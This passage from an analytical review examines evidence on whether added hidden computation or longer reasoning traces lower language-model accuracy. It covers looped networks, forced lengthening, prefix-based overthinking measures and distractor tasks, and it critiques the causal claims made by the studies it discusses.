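Accuracy on whole problems also rose, from 38.1 percent with one pass to 40.6 percent with two on a set of mathematics competition problems. When Fu and colleagues ran the second pass only on tokens that the first pass seemed to get wrong, the score rose to 47.9 percent. They identified those tokens with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, so some of that improvement comes from the larger model's knowledge. Still, a model can gain from added computation and lose part of that gain by applying it to every token.

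Another of their designs, which also ran every token through two passes in training and in use, was less accurate than the ordinary one-pass model. It averaged 39.9 percent over nine benchmarks, against 47.5 for the one-pass model, and scored 16.4 against 39.0 on one set of programming problems. But the two models were trained separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra computation. Qwen3 was originally a one-pass network, and converting it may have lowered accuracy by more than the second pass could raise it.

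### How later passes spoil good work

Li and Muhtar's team give the most detailed account of how extra passes lower accuracy. They studied TRM, a network of 7 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles by looping through its layers. TRM is a clean example of computation without words because it is not a language model and writes no reasoning. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layers, close to the 504 used in training, and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872 layers.

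TRM was losing answers it had already found. Over the second half of the run, it changed 20.9 percent of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once. Shortly after it solved a puzzle, its hidden state almost settled, changing by 3 percent per update, but the changes then grew to 10 percent and stayed there. Thirty-six updates after solving a puzzle, it had lost the solution in 19.7 percent of cases.

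Li and colleagues blame the way TRM connects one pass to the next. Each pass replaces the entire hidden state with its own output, so earlier work survives only if the new output preserves it. One bad update can overwrite a good state, and every later pass starts from the damaged version.

However, the decline may not be typical even of TRM. In another test in the same paper, a retrained TRM scored 83.65 percent after 24,960 layers, far above the 62.2 percent peak, so the result seems at least to depend heavily on the training run.

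Their repair, InfiLoop, stops new outputs from replacing the old state wholesale. If h is the hidden state and z is the block's new output, the state after pass t is

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) × (z(t) − h(t−1))

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the new output replaces the state, as in TRM, and at 0 the state is unchanged. The network learns to score each output, and γ depends on how the newest score compares with the earlier ones, with older scores counting less. In InfiLoop, γ averaged about 0.40 while the network was searching, jumped to 0.91 when a complete solution appeared, and then settled at 0.56. Every puzzle it had solved stayed solved over the next 36 updates. Its accuracy rose from 90.9 percent after 1,872 layers to 92.74 percent after 24,960.

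A version without the learned score still reached 84.1 percent, so changing the state gradually probably accounts for much of the improvement. The rest comes from the score, which favours outputs with fewer errors. Sudoku may suit this method unusually well, because a finished grid either obeys the rules or breaks them, while a half-finished argument can't be judged so clearly.

To fix this, Fu and colleagues propose skipping unnecessary passes. In Think-at-Hard, a small additional network uses the hidden states from the first pass to select about 7 percent of tokens for a second. This raised the average score across nine benchmarks from 47.5 to 51.3 percent. The finished model still scored 49.6 percent when stopped after one pass, so more than half of the improvement came from the new training. The remaining 1.7 points came from adding the extra passes with the same weights, so more computation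 helped in that comparison.

Additional passes kept helping as long as few tokens received them. On five mathematics benchmarks, models that allowed up to two passes averaged 52.8 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for up to three and 54.0 percent for up to four. A version that divided its tokens evenly among one, two and three passes averaged 48.6 percent, barely above the ordinary model's 47.8.

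Supplying the problem again at every pass, as Bansal and colleagues did, may prevent a decline, since none of the three language models that re-read the problem lost accuracy. But those models were also trained with a random number of passes, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two features. TRM lost solutions even though it receives the puzzle at every pass, and LoopUS stayed level without re-reading its prompt. Olszowiec and colleagues found that a majority vote among the passes never beat the best single pass, even though for 3 to 11 percent of prompt tokens some earlier pass had the right prediction and the last one did not.

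### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 depends on the claim that computation alone cannot mislead a model that fails to ignore it. TRM and Ouro are counterexamples, since both became less accurate with extra passes that produced no words. Computation alone can therefore lower accuracy, so a decline cannot by itself refute the pure computation account.

These experiments do not show how large that chance is. Four of the eight looped language models declined in accuracy, but all four belong to the Ouro family, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The clearest losses were also small, at 2.5 points for Ouro-1.4B and 4.1 points for TRM on Sudoku. A defender of the added-computation account would need much stronger evidence to explain a 20-point fall in written reasoning this way.

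More computation without words does not always lower accuracy. Huginn levelled off, InfiLoop was still improving at depths where TRM had begun to fail, and Think-at-Hard gained from a few well-placed passes. The derivation of monotone gain assumes that a model can ignore steps it doesn't need, and these systems come close to meeting that condition. InfiLoop limits how far a poor update can change its state, and Think-at-Hard skips most second passes.

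### Hidden states have content too

A critic might reply that the computation in all these cases still has content. When TRM replaces a correct 7 with a 4, its hidden state comes to encode something false, which looks much like writing a false line in a trace. The transplant experiments also support this objection, because changing what the dots' hidden states encoded changed the model's answers.

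That is true, but the pure computation account already allows hidden states to have content of this kind. If a wrong internal value counts as a failure of content, so does every wrong result from a calculator with a faulty circuit, and the two accounts no longer differ.

The accounts do disagree about what the text means to a reader and about which tokens go back into the network. The extra passes in TRM and Ouro produce no tokens, so they have no content in either sense, yet accuracy still fell. Scrambled filler is a partial exception because the choice of tokens affected accuracy, even though the tokens conveyed nothing about the question.

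A more serious difficulty for the defender is that loops and written reasoning lose correct results in different ways. A later pass through a loop can overwrite the hidden state that held the right answer. When a reasoning model writes 408, the token stays in its context, where later positions can attend to it. The model loses that result only if it fails to use it or relies on something else it writes. Ordinary transformers also run every token through the same number of layers, so they have no equivalent of Ouro's fifth pass. Filler tokens are a closer match to written reasoning, because the hidden states at earlier dots stay in place as more are added, but the evidence that dots lower accuracy is much weaker than the evidence from loops.

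## How accuracy declines are measured, and whether length causes them

Premise 2 claims that accuracy sometimes falls as reasoning gets longer and that the added reasoning causes the fall. Many results support the first claim. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes accuracy as often following an inverted U, rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. The causal claim is harder to establish because long and short traces usually differ in ways other than length.

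Researchers obtain traces of different lengths in four main ways:

- They let a model answer freely many times and rank the traces by length. Nothing about these traces is artificial, but the ranking can only show a correlation.
- They request a budget, through an effort setting or in the prompt. If average accuracy changes, the request caused the change. But the model still decides how much to write, and it may also approach the problem differently.
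- They use forced lengthening. This extends every trace, whether or not the model was doing well, but it also puts words into the trace that the model did not choose.
- They cut a finished trace after each step and make the model answer from the part before the cut, called a prefix. This shows when a right answer first appears and whether it survives, though the model has to answer at points where it would normally have gone on.

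### Long traces and struggling models

*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports a typical result from free samples. A small reasoning model, Nemotron-4B, answered each of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. When the researchers sorted the 960 traces into five groups by word count, accuracy fell with each step from the shortest group to the longest. They took this to confirm that the extra computation in the longer traces was largely unproductive.

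That does not follow, because each group mixes attempts at all thirty problems. If hard problems get longer traces and more wrong answers, the group with the longest traces will contain more attempts at hard problems. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgement calls in long tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna produced the most reasoning tokens on the type of question they got wrong most often. But according to *Performative Thinking?* (2025), trace length is related to difficulty on problems close to a model's training data, not on problems with a different structure. Mixing problems may therefore bias the comparison heavily on one benchmark and not at all on another.

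Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but a model can still find a good approach on one attempt and struggle on the next. Suppose it attempts a question 100 times. On 70 attempts it takes a direct approach, writes 500 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time. On the other 30 it starts badly, writes 2,000 tokens and is right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy is then 40 points lower on the longer attempts, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.44.

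Yet the added length may have no effect on accuracy. If an experimenter padded the direct attempts to 2,000 tokens, they might still be right 90 percent of the time. The extra tokens might even help. Suppose the struggling attempts would have been right only 20 percent of the time if the model had stopped at 500 tokens. The next 1,500 tokens would then have raised their accuracy from 20 to 50 percent, but the ranked samples would look the same.

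Real models do seem to have bad starts of this kind. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled 128 answers per problem from two small models and found that longer answers were less accurate, even among answers to the same problem. When they read traces of different lengths for the same problem, the long ones typically contained a critical early mistake, such as choosing the wrong method. They then cut wrong traces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of their length and had the model continue from each cut. For most wrong traces, the first 20 percent was enough to make the model clearly less accurate than if it had started afresh, so much of the damage came before the trace was long. But accuracy fell further with longer prefixes, so the later tokens may also have done some harm.

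*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of different lengths to the same question for three small Qwen3 models. Accuracy varied clearly with length only on questions that a model got right between 25 and 75 percent of the time, where it was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for much shorter or longer ones. The method may produce part of this peak by itself, because it scales every length by the average and spread of the correct answers, which therefore cluster around the middle. The longest answers also still include attempts where the model was struggling.

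The size of the decline also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, into ten groups by length. Accuracy fell most for DeepSeek R1 and smaller models trained on its traces. It fell by about 27 points for QwQ-32B and hardly at all for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which still scored 84.4 percent on its longest answers. The paper's explanation is that an unusually long trace is a sign of trouble in the R1 models but is normal for Qwen3. This is plausible, but sorting answers by length cannot test it.

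### Same plan, different length

Wang and Reid tried to remove the effect of struggling by comparing traces that solve a problem in the same way. They had 25 models answer each question many times, then paired a shorter trace with one from the same model that was at least 1.5 times as long. A separate language model read each pair with the numbers masked and judged whether both traces followed the same plan, and they used only the pairs that did. The model had produced both traces itself, with no text rewritten or supplied.

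In the raw samples from one model, Qwen3-4B, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. With the plan fixed, the difference in accuracy between longer and shorter traces on MATH-500 was as follows, in percentage points with 95 percent intervals:

| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
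| Models distilled from DeepSeek R1 | +1.9 (+1.0 to +2.7) | +3.2 (+2.2 to +4.3) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to +2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The pooled difference for the independently trained reasoning models is tiny, at −0.005 as a proportion. It is not directly comparable with −0.252, because it is a difference in accuracy across 13 models, while −0.252 is a correlation in a single model. Measuring how much of the decline disappeared would require the accuracy gap between long and short traces in the same models before matching.

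Wang and Reid also had language models label what the longer trace in each pair added, without telling them which trace was right. Restatement and elaboration were no more common when only the longer trace was right than when only the shorter one was. Checking was more common when only the longer trace was right, for both the distilled and the independently trained models. This fits the content account, although a check may also be easier to complete when the answer is already right.

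The more serious problem is that holding the plan constant may remove the harm the comparison is meant to measure. Overthinking often involves a change of plan. The model reaches the right answer, expresses doubt about it, tries another method and ends with a wrong answer. A judge would probably classify this trace and a short, direct one as following different plans, so the pair would be excluded from the comparison.

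Suppose extended reasoning makes 10 percent of traces drift in this way and cuts their accuracy from 80 to 30 percent. Overall accuracy then falls by 5 points, but a comparison restricted to the other 90 percent would find no effect, however many pairs it included. Some harmful traces would remain after matching, such as those where the model repeats the same steps but makes an arithmetic error, because the judge cannot see the numbers.

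Wang and Reid write that the apparent overthinking penalty "dissolves" once the plan is fixed. Their data support the narrower conclusion that models lose almost no accuracy when they use more words to carry out a given plan. They don't show whether more reasoning makes a model abandon a good plan.

### Answers from unfinished traces

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for that kind of drift within single traces. They let a model finish its reasoning, split the trace at its line breaks and tested every prefix, including an empty one. After each prefix they added a sentence in which the model claims to have suddenly got the answer, followed by the opening of an answer box. They counted a trace as harmful overthinking if some prefix led to the right answer but the complete trace led to a wrong one.

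Most of their tests used models that answer questions about images, but they also tested two models on text alone. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | No reasoning (%) | Complete trace (%) | Right at some prefix (%) | Right at some prefix, wrong at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
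| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Caldarella and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy a model would gain by stopping at its first correct prefix. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 would go from 58.3 to 91.7 percent. This gain must equal the share of traces that were right earlier and wrong at the end, because a trace that ends right is also right at some prefix, namely the whole trace. The gain is therefore not evidence of harm beyond that share.

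Choosing the first correct prefix would also beat the final answer if answers merely fluctuated at random. Imagine a trace with ten prefixes, the last being the complete trace, and suppose that each independently gives the right answer half the time. Accuracy is 50 percent at every length, so reasoning longer neither helps nor harms. But the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.999

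Stopping at the first correct prefix would therefore score 99.9 percent, and 49.9 percent of traces would count as harmful overthinking. This stopping rule requires knowing the correct answer. Someone with the same answer key could instead stop at the first wrong prefix, score 0.1 percent, and conclude that models need to reason for longer.

Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, so real answers don't vary independently and the effect is weaker than this. But real traces offer many more chances. Qwen3's averaged 372.5 steps on AIME 2025.

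Caldarella and colleagues have some evidence that chance is not the whole explanation. If lucky guesses produced the early correct answers, harmful overthinking should be more common in multiple-choice questions, where a guess often succeeds. They found the opposite on the image benchmarks, with a rate of 0.11 for multiple-choice questions and 0.24 for free-form questions. This is a good argument against blind guessing, but a weaker one against the possibility that the model switches between two or three answers it has worked out, which can happen in either format. The free-form questions may also have been harder.

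They then repeated part of the study with different random seeds, a different sentence to force the answer, and a different model to extract it. Ranking the questions by the position of the first correct prefix gave much the same order each time. But random fluctuation could also produce this consistency. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on one question and 10 percent on another will usually reach its first correct answer sooner on the easier one, whatever the seed. The researchers did not compute how much harmful overthinking to expect by chance.

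In some traces the change of answer has a visible cause. One model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then claimed that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 harmful traces, and it attributed most to logical errors or misread images and few to faulty calculation. However, they instructed it to pick the best available category even in ambiguous cases, and no category covered answers that changed without a clear error, so the classification can't show how many traces contained a clear error.

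They also report that a model's chance of still being right drops to about 0.2 roughly 100 steps after it first reaches the right answer. The image models' traces averaged only about 17 steps, so traces that run this long are unusual and are probably ones in which the model was struggling.

The most informative test of premise 2 may be one that does not use the answer key. Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models as soon as their answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Accuracy averaged 66.5 percent with complete traces, 64.3 percent when the answer had to stay the same for five steps, and 63.2 percent when it had to stay the same for two. Stopping earlier lowered accuracy on average, and reasoning to the end also produced large gains in the text-only results. Models lose some correct answers as they continue, but here they gained more than they lost.

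### Requested budgets and current models

Requesting more reasoning is the simplest way to test for a decline in accuracy, and most of the evidence on models released in 2026 comes from this method. No forced-lengthening or prefix study of a 2026 model seems to have appeared yet. One reason may be that outside researchers cannot block a closed commercial model's stop signal.

On tasks that need many steps, more effort has mostly helped these models. According to DeepSeek figures cited in *Exstill* (2026), the company's V4.1-Flash model rose from 67.1 to 76.3 percent across eight reasoning benchmarks when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 points on spatial-order problems when its reasoning effort went from none to low.

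In other tests, accuracy mostly changed little. In *The Tasteful Agent*, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 0.2 points from the lowest to the highest effort setting, while GPT-5.6 Luna rose 2.2. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. As effort increased, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 93.7 to 94.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 92.2 to 91.8. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 rose from 2.4 to 10.6 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve even at 31 times the cost per puzzle, but the test's 85 puzzles are too few to detect a small change in either direction.

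The results look more like gains that level off at a point that depends on the task, and none shows a convincing decline. In the visual puzzles, the models seem to lack the right information from the image, and further reasoning does not supply it. Gema and colleagues found in 2025 that tasks designed to distract a model can produce larger losses under a requested reasoning budget.

A flat or rising accuracy curve is also weak evidence that long reasoning is harmless. The developer chooses what each setting does and presumably avoids settings that make the model worse. A model asked to reason longer may also stop once it settles on an answer, before it passes the point where reasoning helps.

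Technical failures can also distort these curves. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), timeouts and other errors caused 35 percent of requests to GPT-5.2 at its highest setting to fail before the model returned an answer. The benchmark reports these failures separately. If a study counted them as wrong answers, server problems could make accuracy appear to fall with longer reasoning.

### Forcing models to continue

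The clearest evidence of a decline comes from experiments that force models to reason for longer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three open models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They extended each reasoning trace several times by inserting "Wait" and measured accuracy after each extension.

On GSM8K, the smallest model normally wrote 385 reasoning tokens and got 82.2 percent of the problems right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent with an average of 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 83.2 percent at 2,657 tokens to 84.7 percent at 4,983, then fell to 78.3 percent at 16,109. Accuracy generally rose and then fell in the same way for the other two models and on AIME 2024.

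Struggling cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because the method extends every trace, including those where the model had taken a direct route. The questions and the model's weights also stay the same, so something about the extension must have caused the fall.

In one of their examples, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150 percent. The task is to calculate his profit. The model normally gives the correct answer, $70,000, and still does after 5,000 tokens. After 12,000 tokens, it answers that he lost $10,000.

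It is less clear that length itself caused the decline. In ordinary writing, "Wait" often introduces a correction, so each added "Wait" implies that the model has made a mistake. The house trace includes several remarks like "I think I'm making a mistake here", even though the preceding steps were right. Comparing "Wait" with an equally long extension that begins neutrally could separate the effect of the word from the effect of length. Forced traces may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the curve to growing randomness in the model's answers.

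They also set an exact budget, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and accuracy again fell at large budgets. This version has an additional flaw, because the reasoning has to end at the limit even in the middle of a step. In one example, the model has to simplify √242. With 256 tokens, it correctly answers 11√2. With 2,048 tokens, it is factoring 242 again when the budget runs out just after "242 = 2 *", and it answers 2. The cut probably caused this error, since the model had already found the right answer several times. A third version, which set a minimum budget, also produced a decline.

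When Ghosal and colleagues divided 16,000 tokens among several independent traces and took the most common answer, the smallest model scored about 10 points above its normal level on GSM8K. Voting itself helps, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it does show that a model can use that much computation on a question without becoming less accurate.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two larger models, R1-32B and s1-32B. They used 60 AIME problems and budgets of up to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens for both models, and by 16,000 it had fallen from 55.8 to 54.9 percent for R1-32B and from 47.6 to 45.8 percent for s1-32B. On GPQA, R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.6 percent at 10,000 tokens to 53.1 percent at 16,000.

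These declines are much smaller than those of Ghosal and colleagues' smallest model, and the evidence for them is weaker. Zhou and colleagues describe the 0.9-point fall as statistically significant, but one problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 points. They say they used deterministic outputs, but one such answer per problem could not produce a 0.9-point fall, so the figures must involve some averaging. Their counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are also puzzling. They describe each count as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the count cannot grow as the starting budget increases, yet they report a rise from 31 to 83.

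To check whether forcing had caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues looked at long traces that R1-32B had written freely. Accuracy fell from 54.2 percent for traces of 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3 percent for those of 12,000–16,000, much as it did in the forced traces. But the struggle confound can affect only the free traces, so the similar declines may have different causes.

Wang and Reid's results suggest that moderate lengthening need not reduce accuracy, even in the kind of model that Ghosal and colleagues tested. Among models distilled from R1, the longer of two traces with the same plan was about 2 points more accurate on MATH-500. The two findings are compatible, since forced lengthening also raised accuracy at first. Accuracy then fell at about six times the smallest model's normal length on MATH-500 and about forty times on GSM8K. The evidence therefore supports the causal claim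 in premise 2 well for small models forced to reason far past their normal stopping point, but much less well for the lengths that models choose themselves.

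## Distraction, spurious features and self-doubt in longer reasoning

According to Premise 3, accuracy falls because of the content of the added tokens. The best support for this comes from questions that models answer correctly unless they reason at length. When a model gets such a question wrong, a reader can often see the mistake develop in the trace.

### Counting to two

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,000 counting questions whose answer is always 2. Each contains distractors, which look relevant but do not bear on the answer. In one question, the model has a board game and a video game and must work out how many games it has. The distractors before the question include a 13 percent probability that the games are imported and a friend's opinion that there are very unlikely to be more than 38. Half of the questions contain numerical distractors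 like these, and half contain snippets of Python code.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models from the first half of 2025, so their results do not describe current models. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the first, they requested a budget of up to 16,384 tokens and told the model, in capitals, to use all of it. (OpenAI's models offered only low, medium and high settings.) In the second, they set no budget, sampled five responses per question and ranked them by length.

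Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. With numerical distractors, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned for longer. With code distractors, it fell to about 80 percent when the researchers requested large reasoning budgets. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further when they did not request a budget. With five numerical distractors, its shortest answers were right 70 percent of the time and its longest 30 percent. It showed no such drop when the researchers requested a budget.

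In the board game example, Claude Opus 4 answers 2 without reasoning. With the largest reasoning budget, it first writes that the total is probably 2, then examines what the precise percentages might mean. It multiplies 13 by 2 to get 26, returns to the simple reading, and then answers 26, which is even and below 38. Gema and colleagues saw this back-and-forth in many traces and noticed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt.

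The written speculation seems to have caused the error, since the wrong answer contains the distractor's 13, the trace contains the multiplication, and the model avoided the mistake when it wrote no trace. The distractor's subject also mattered. The harmful distractors were those that suggested a calculation. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, even though one of them mentioned 4 as a total that most models agree on.

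Some questions could mislead models without an added distractor because their wording resembled a famous puzzle. One describes a room of people with a 50.7 percent chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 again got worse with longer reasoning. In their traces, they typically named the paradox first, then applied its complicated solution. When prompts requested a reasoning budget, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

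### Re-reading the prompt without words

A defender of the pure computation account can accept these results and deny that the words in the trace lowered accuracy. The 13 was already in the prompt, so the model can attend to it from every new position, and doubling 13 is easy enough for one forward pass. A longer trace gives the model more positions at which to do this, and the same thing might happen if the trace were a row of dots. In that case, the written multiplication would only record a calculation that the hidden states had already performed.

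The other findings fit this explanation too. Hidden states can distinguish a percentage from a remark about philosophy, so a silent process could also be more easily distracted by one than the other. A model could recognise the birthday paradox while it processes the prompt, before it writes the paradox's name.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by adding distractors to 11 existing benchmarks. Distractors written to resemble the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score (a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight) from 77.8 to 48.0. When they grouped questions by how closely the distractor resembled the question, closer resemblance went with longer traces and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the amount of added text does not explain the longer reasoning.

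Lee and colleagues conclude that more reasoning often lowers accuracy when distractors are present. But a distractor that closely resembles the question could cause both the long trace and the error, without the length itself contributing to the error.

They also measured attention in a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on the counting questions from Gema and colleagues. The model attended much more strongly to the distractors when it answered wrongly. Silently re-reading the prompt would produce this pattern, but so would writing about the distractors.

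Their training experiment slightly favours the content account. With distractors that resembled the question, a related model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 24.6 before training and 31.5 after training that rewarded only correct answers. The average rose to 33.4 when training also rewarded quoting or paraphrasing the useful information in the trace, and fewer traces went wrong as this training progressed. But a model that learns to quote the right passage also learns to attend to it, so the training may have improved its hidden states as well as its words.

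### From study hours to sleep

Gema and colleagues' second task was to predict students' grades, on a scale from 0 to 10, from records of how they spent their time. In the real data, study hours correlated with grades at 0.73, and the other features predicted little. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep, stress and physical activity, and its average error increased.

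One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 and was physically active for 9. His actual grade was 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. The long trace included an argument that exhaustion would undo the benefit of his studying.

That argument makes sense if the student really does nine hours of sport a day, but the five activities in his record add up to exactly 24 hours, as they do in the other three student records printed in the paper. Physical activity in this dataset may therefore be the hours left over from the other activities. If so, the model drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading label, and longer reasoning gave that conclusion more influence on the prediction.

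Adding worked examples to the prompt (8 or 16 other students with their grades) improved predictions, and longer reasoning stopped making them worse, except for o3-mini. In the traces, models looked for the most similar student. For one student whose grade was 8.98, Claude Opus 4 predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with the largest reasoning budget.

In another version of the data, more study correlated with higher grades overall but with lower grades within each group of students. Examples from one group did not help models predict grades in another. The models' errors were large and stayed about the same at every length of reasoning.

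The traces suggest that written arguments about tiredness lowered the predictions. A prediction of this kind is roughly a weighted sum:

predicted grade = b + w₁ × study + w₂ × sleep + w₃ × activity + w₄ × stress

A model can change how much weight it gives each feature without using words. Its hidden states could encode these weights, and later positions could bring in more of what it learned in training about sleep and stress. Worked examples could correct the weights through attention alone, so their success fits either account.

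The content account offers a specific reason for the direction of the change. A written assessment tends to go through the features one by one, as the traces for this student do, and comment on each whether or not it predicts grades. On this account, the model then gives study hours less weight because the trace also contains several plausible reasons for a lower grade. Nobody has shown whether extra silent computation would also shift weight away from study hours.

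### Second-guessing correct deductions

The third task used 200 zebra puzzles, in which a solver works out who is where from a list of clues. Each puzzle describes five to eight people in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on. Gema and colleagues estimate that even the largest puzzles need only about 6,400 tokens if the solver makes no wrong turns.

In free samples, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. The researchers compared the shortest and longest traces and found that the models worked through the clues in order in the short ones, but tried many arrangements and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions in the long ones.

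One puzzle asks for the position of the person who supports the Tennessee Titans. The shortest trace, at 6,205 tokens, led to the correct answer, position 8, while the longest, at 21,774 tokens, led to position 5. In the text after the longest trace, the model considered the correct arrangement, with the squash player at position 6, the person who likes fishing at 7 and the Titans supporter at 8. It rejected this arrangement because the person at position 6 likes dancing and the person at 7 plays tennis. But dancing and fishing are hobbies, while squash and tennis are sports, so the same person can have one of each.

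The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* also reports that some models discard a correct answer they have been given and resume reasoning. *BrainBench* (2026), a common-sense test, finds that longer thinking helps with questions about what people mean in social situations, but can lower accuracy on simple physics questions where the model's first answer was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that long deliberation is associated with failure when models have to infer what other people believe, partly because they "correct" themselves wrongly. Limiting their reasoning tokens reduced the problem. This reduction is better evidence that continued reasoning can cause errors, though a token limit removes computation as well as text.

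*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225 percent more tokens than right ones and changed approach 418 percent more often. Difficulty with the problem could explain both figures. The paper itself attributes errors in long reasoning to the limited capacity of attention, an explanation that doesn't depend on what the words mean.

Self-doubt can also occur in a model's hidden states. The model might represent the right answer there and then compute a different one at a later position, much as the looped models in Fu and colleagues' work on latent overthinking lost correct predictions on a second pass. In that case, the written "Wait" would accompany the change without causing it.

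This is harder to believe for zebra puzzles than for counting questions. Filling in a grid takes between 25 and 64 deductions, many of which depend on earlier ones, and that is probably too many for a single forward pass. If the model writes down a wrong result, or rejects a right one in writing, the next deductions build on that mistake.

### Rises, falls and free samples

Gema and colleagues counted a change in accuracy as a rise or fall if it exceeded 2 percentage points and the confidence intervals did not overlap. For grades, the threshold was a change of 0.05 in the typical error. The table shows how many of the nine models had each result.

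| Task | Budget requested: fell | Rose | Flat or noisy | Free samples: fell | Rose | Flat or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, no worked examples | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Grades, with worked examples | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
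| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 24 |

With requested budgets, accuracy rose as often as it fell. In free samples it fell in 21 cases and never rose. (A few cases are open to dispute. For example, the paper's main text describes a pronounced decline for DeepSeek R1 on zebra puzzles with requested budgets, but its summary of the results marks the trend as noisy.)

On the zebra puzzles, asking for more reasoning raised accuracy in four models and clearly lowered it in none. Gema and colleagues infer from these puzzles that models overthink more when they choose their own reasoning length, but models can also reason for longer because they are struggling. The nine declines seen when models chose their own length are therefore weak evidence that length did any harm. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70 to 30 percent is weak evidence for the same reason.

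The best evidence that longer reasoning caused a decline comes from the three Claude models on the counting questions and from four models on the grades. The instruction to use every token may have implied that the questions were harder than they looked. However, the Claude models' accuracy also fell on the numerical distractors when they were told they did not need to use the whole budget.

Accuracy showed no comparable decline on more ordinary tests. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 had stable accuracy on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with irrelevant facts added, though their traces on these problems were shorter than 1,000 tokens. Their accuracy also mostly held steady or improved on an older collection of tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

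Neither task supports premise 3 well. The counting questions provide good evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, but they are so simple that a silent process could easily produce the same errors. Errors on the zebra puzzles are much harder to explain without words, but the evidence that length caused them is poor.

### Tasks where verbal thinking also harms people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which reasoning hurts models. They tested models from 2024 on six tasks from psychology research that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. They mostly compared answering directly with reasoning step by step, so their results concern whether reasoning hurts at all, not whether longer reasoning hurts more.

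In the first task, models judged whether a string of letters followed the same hidden pattern as 15 examples. People often learn to recognize such patterns without being able to describe them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5 percent to 64.4 percent when it reasoned before answering, and most other models also declined, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The often-quoted drop of 36.3 points compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, a different model that always reasons, so reasoning may not account for all of it.

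In the second task, models had to pick out a face they had already seen from five similar ones. All six vision models scored lower with reasoning, and GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent. Language is poorly suited to describing small differences between faces, and people who describe a face in words also become worse at recognising it.

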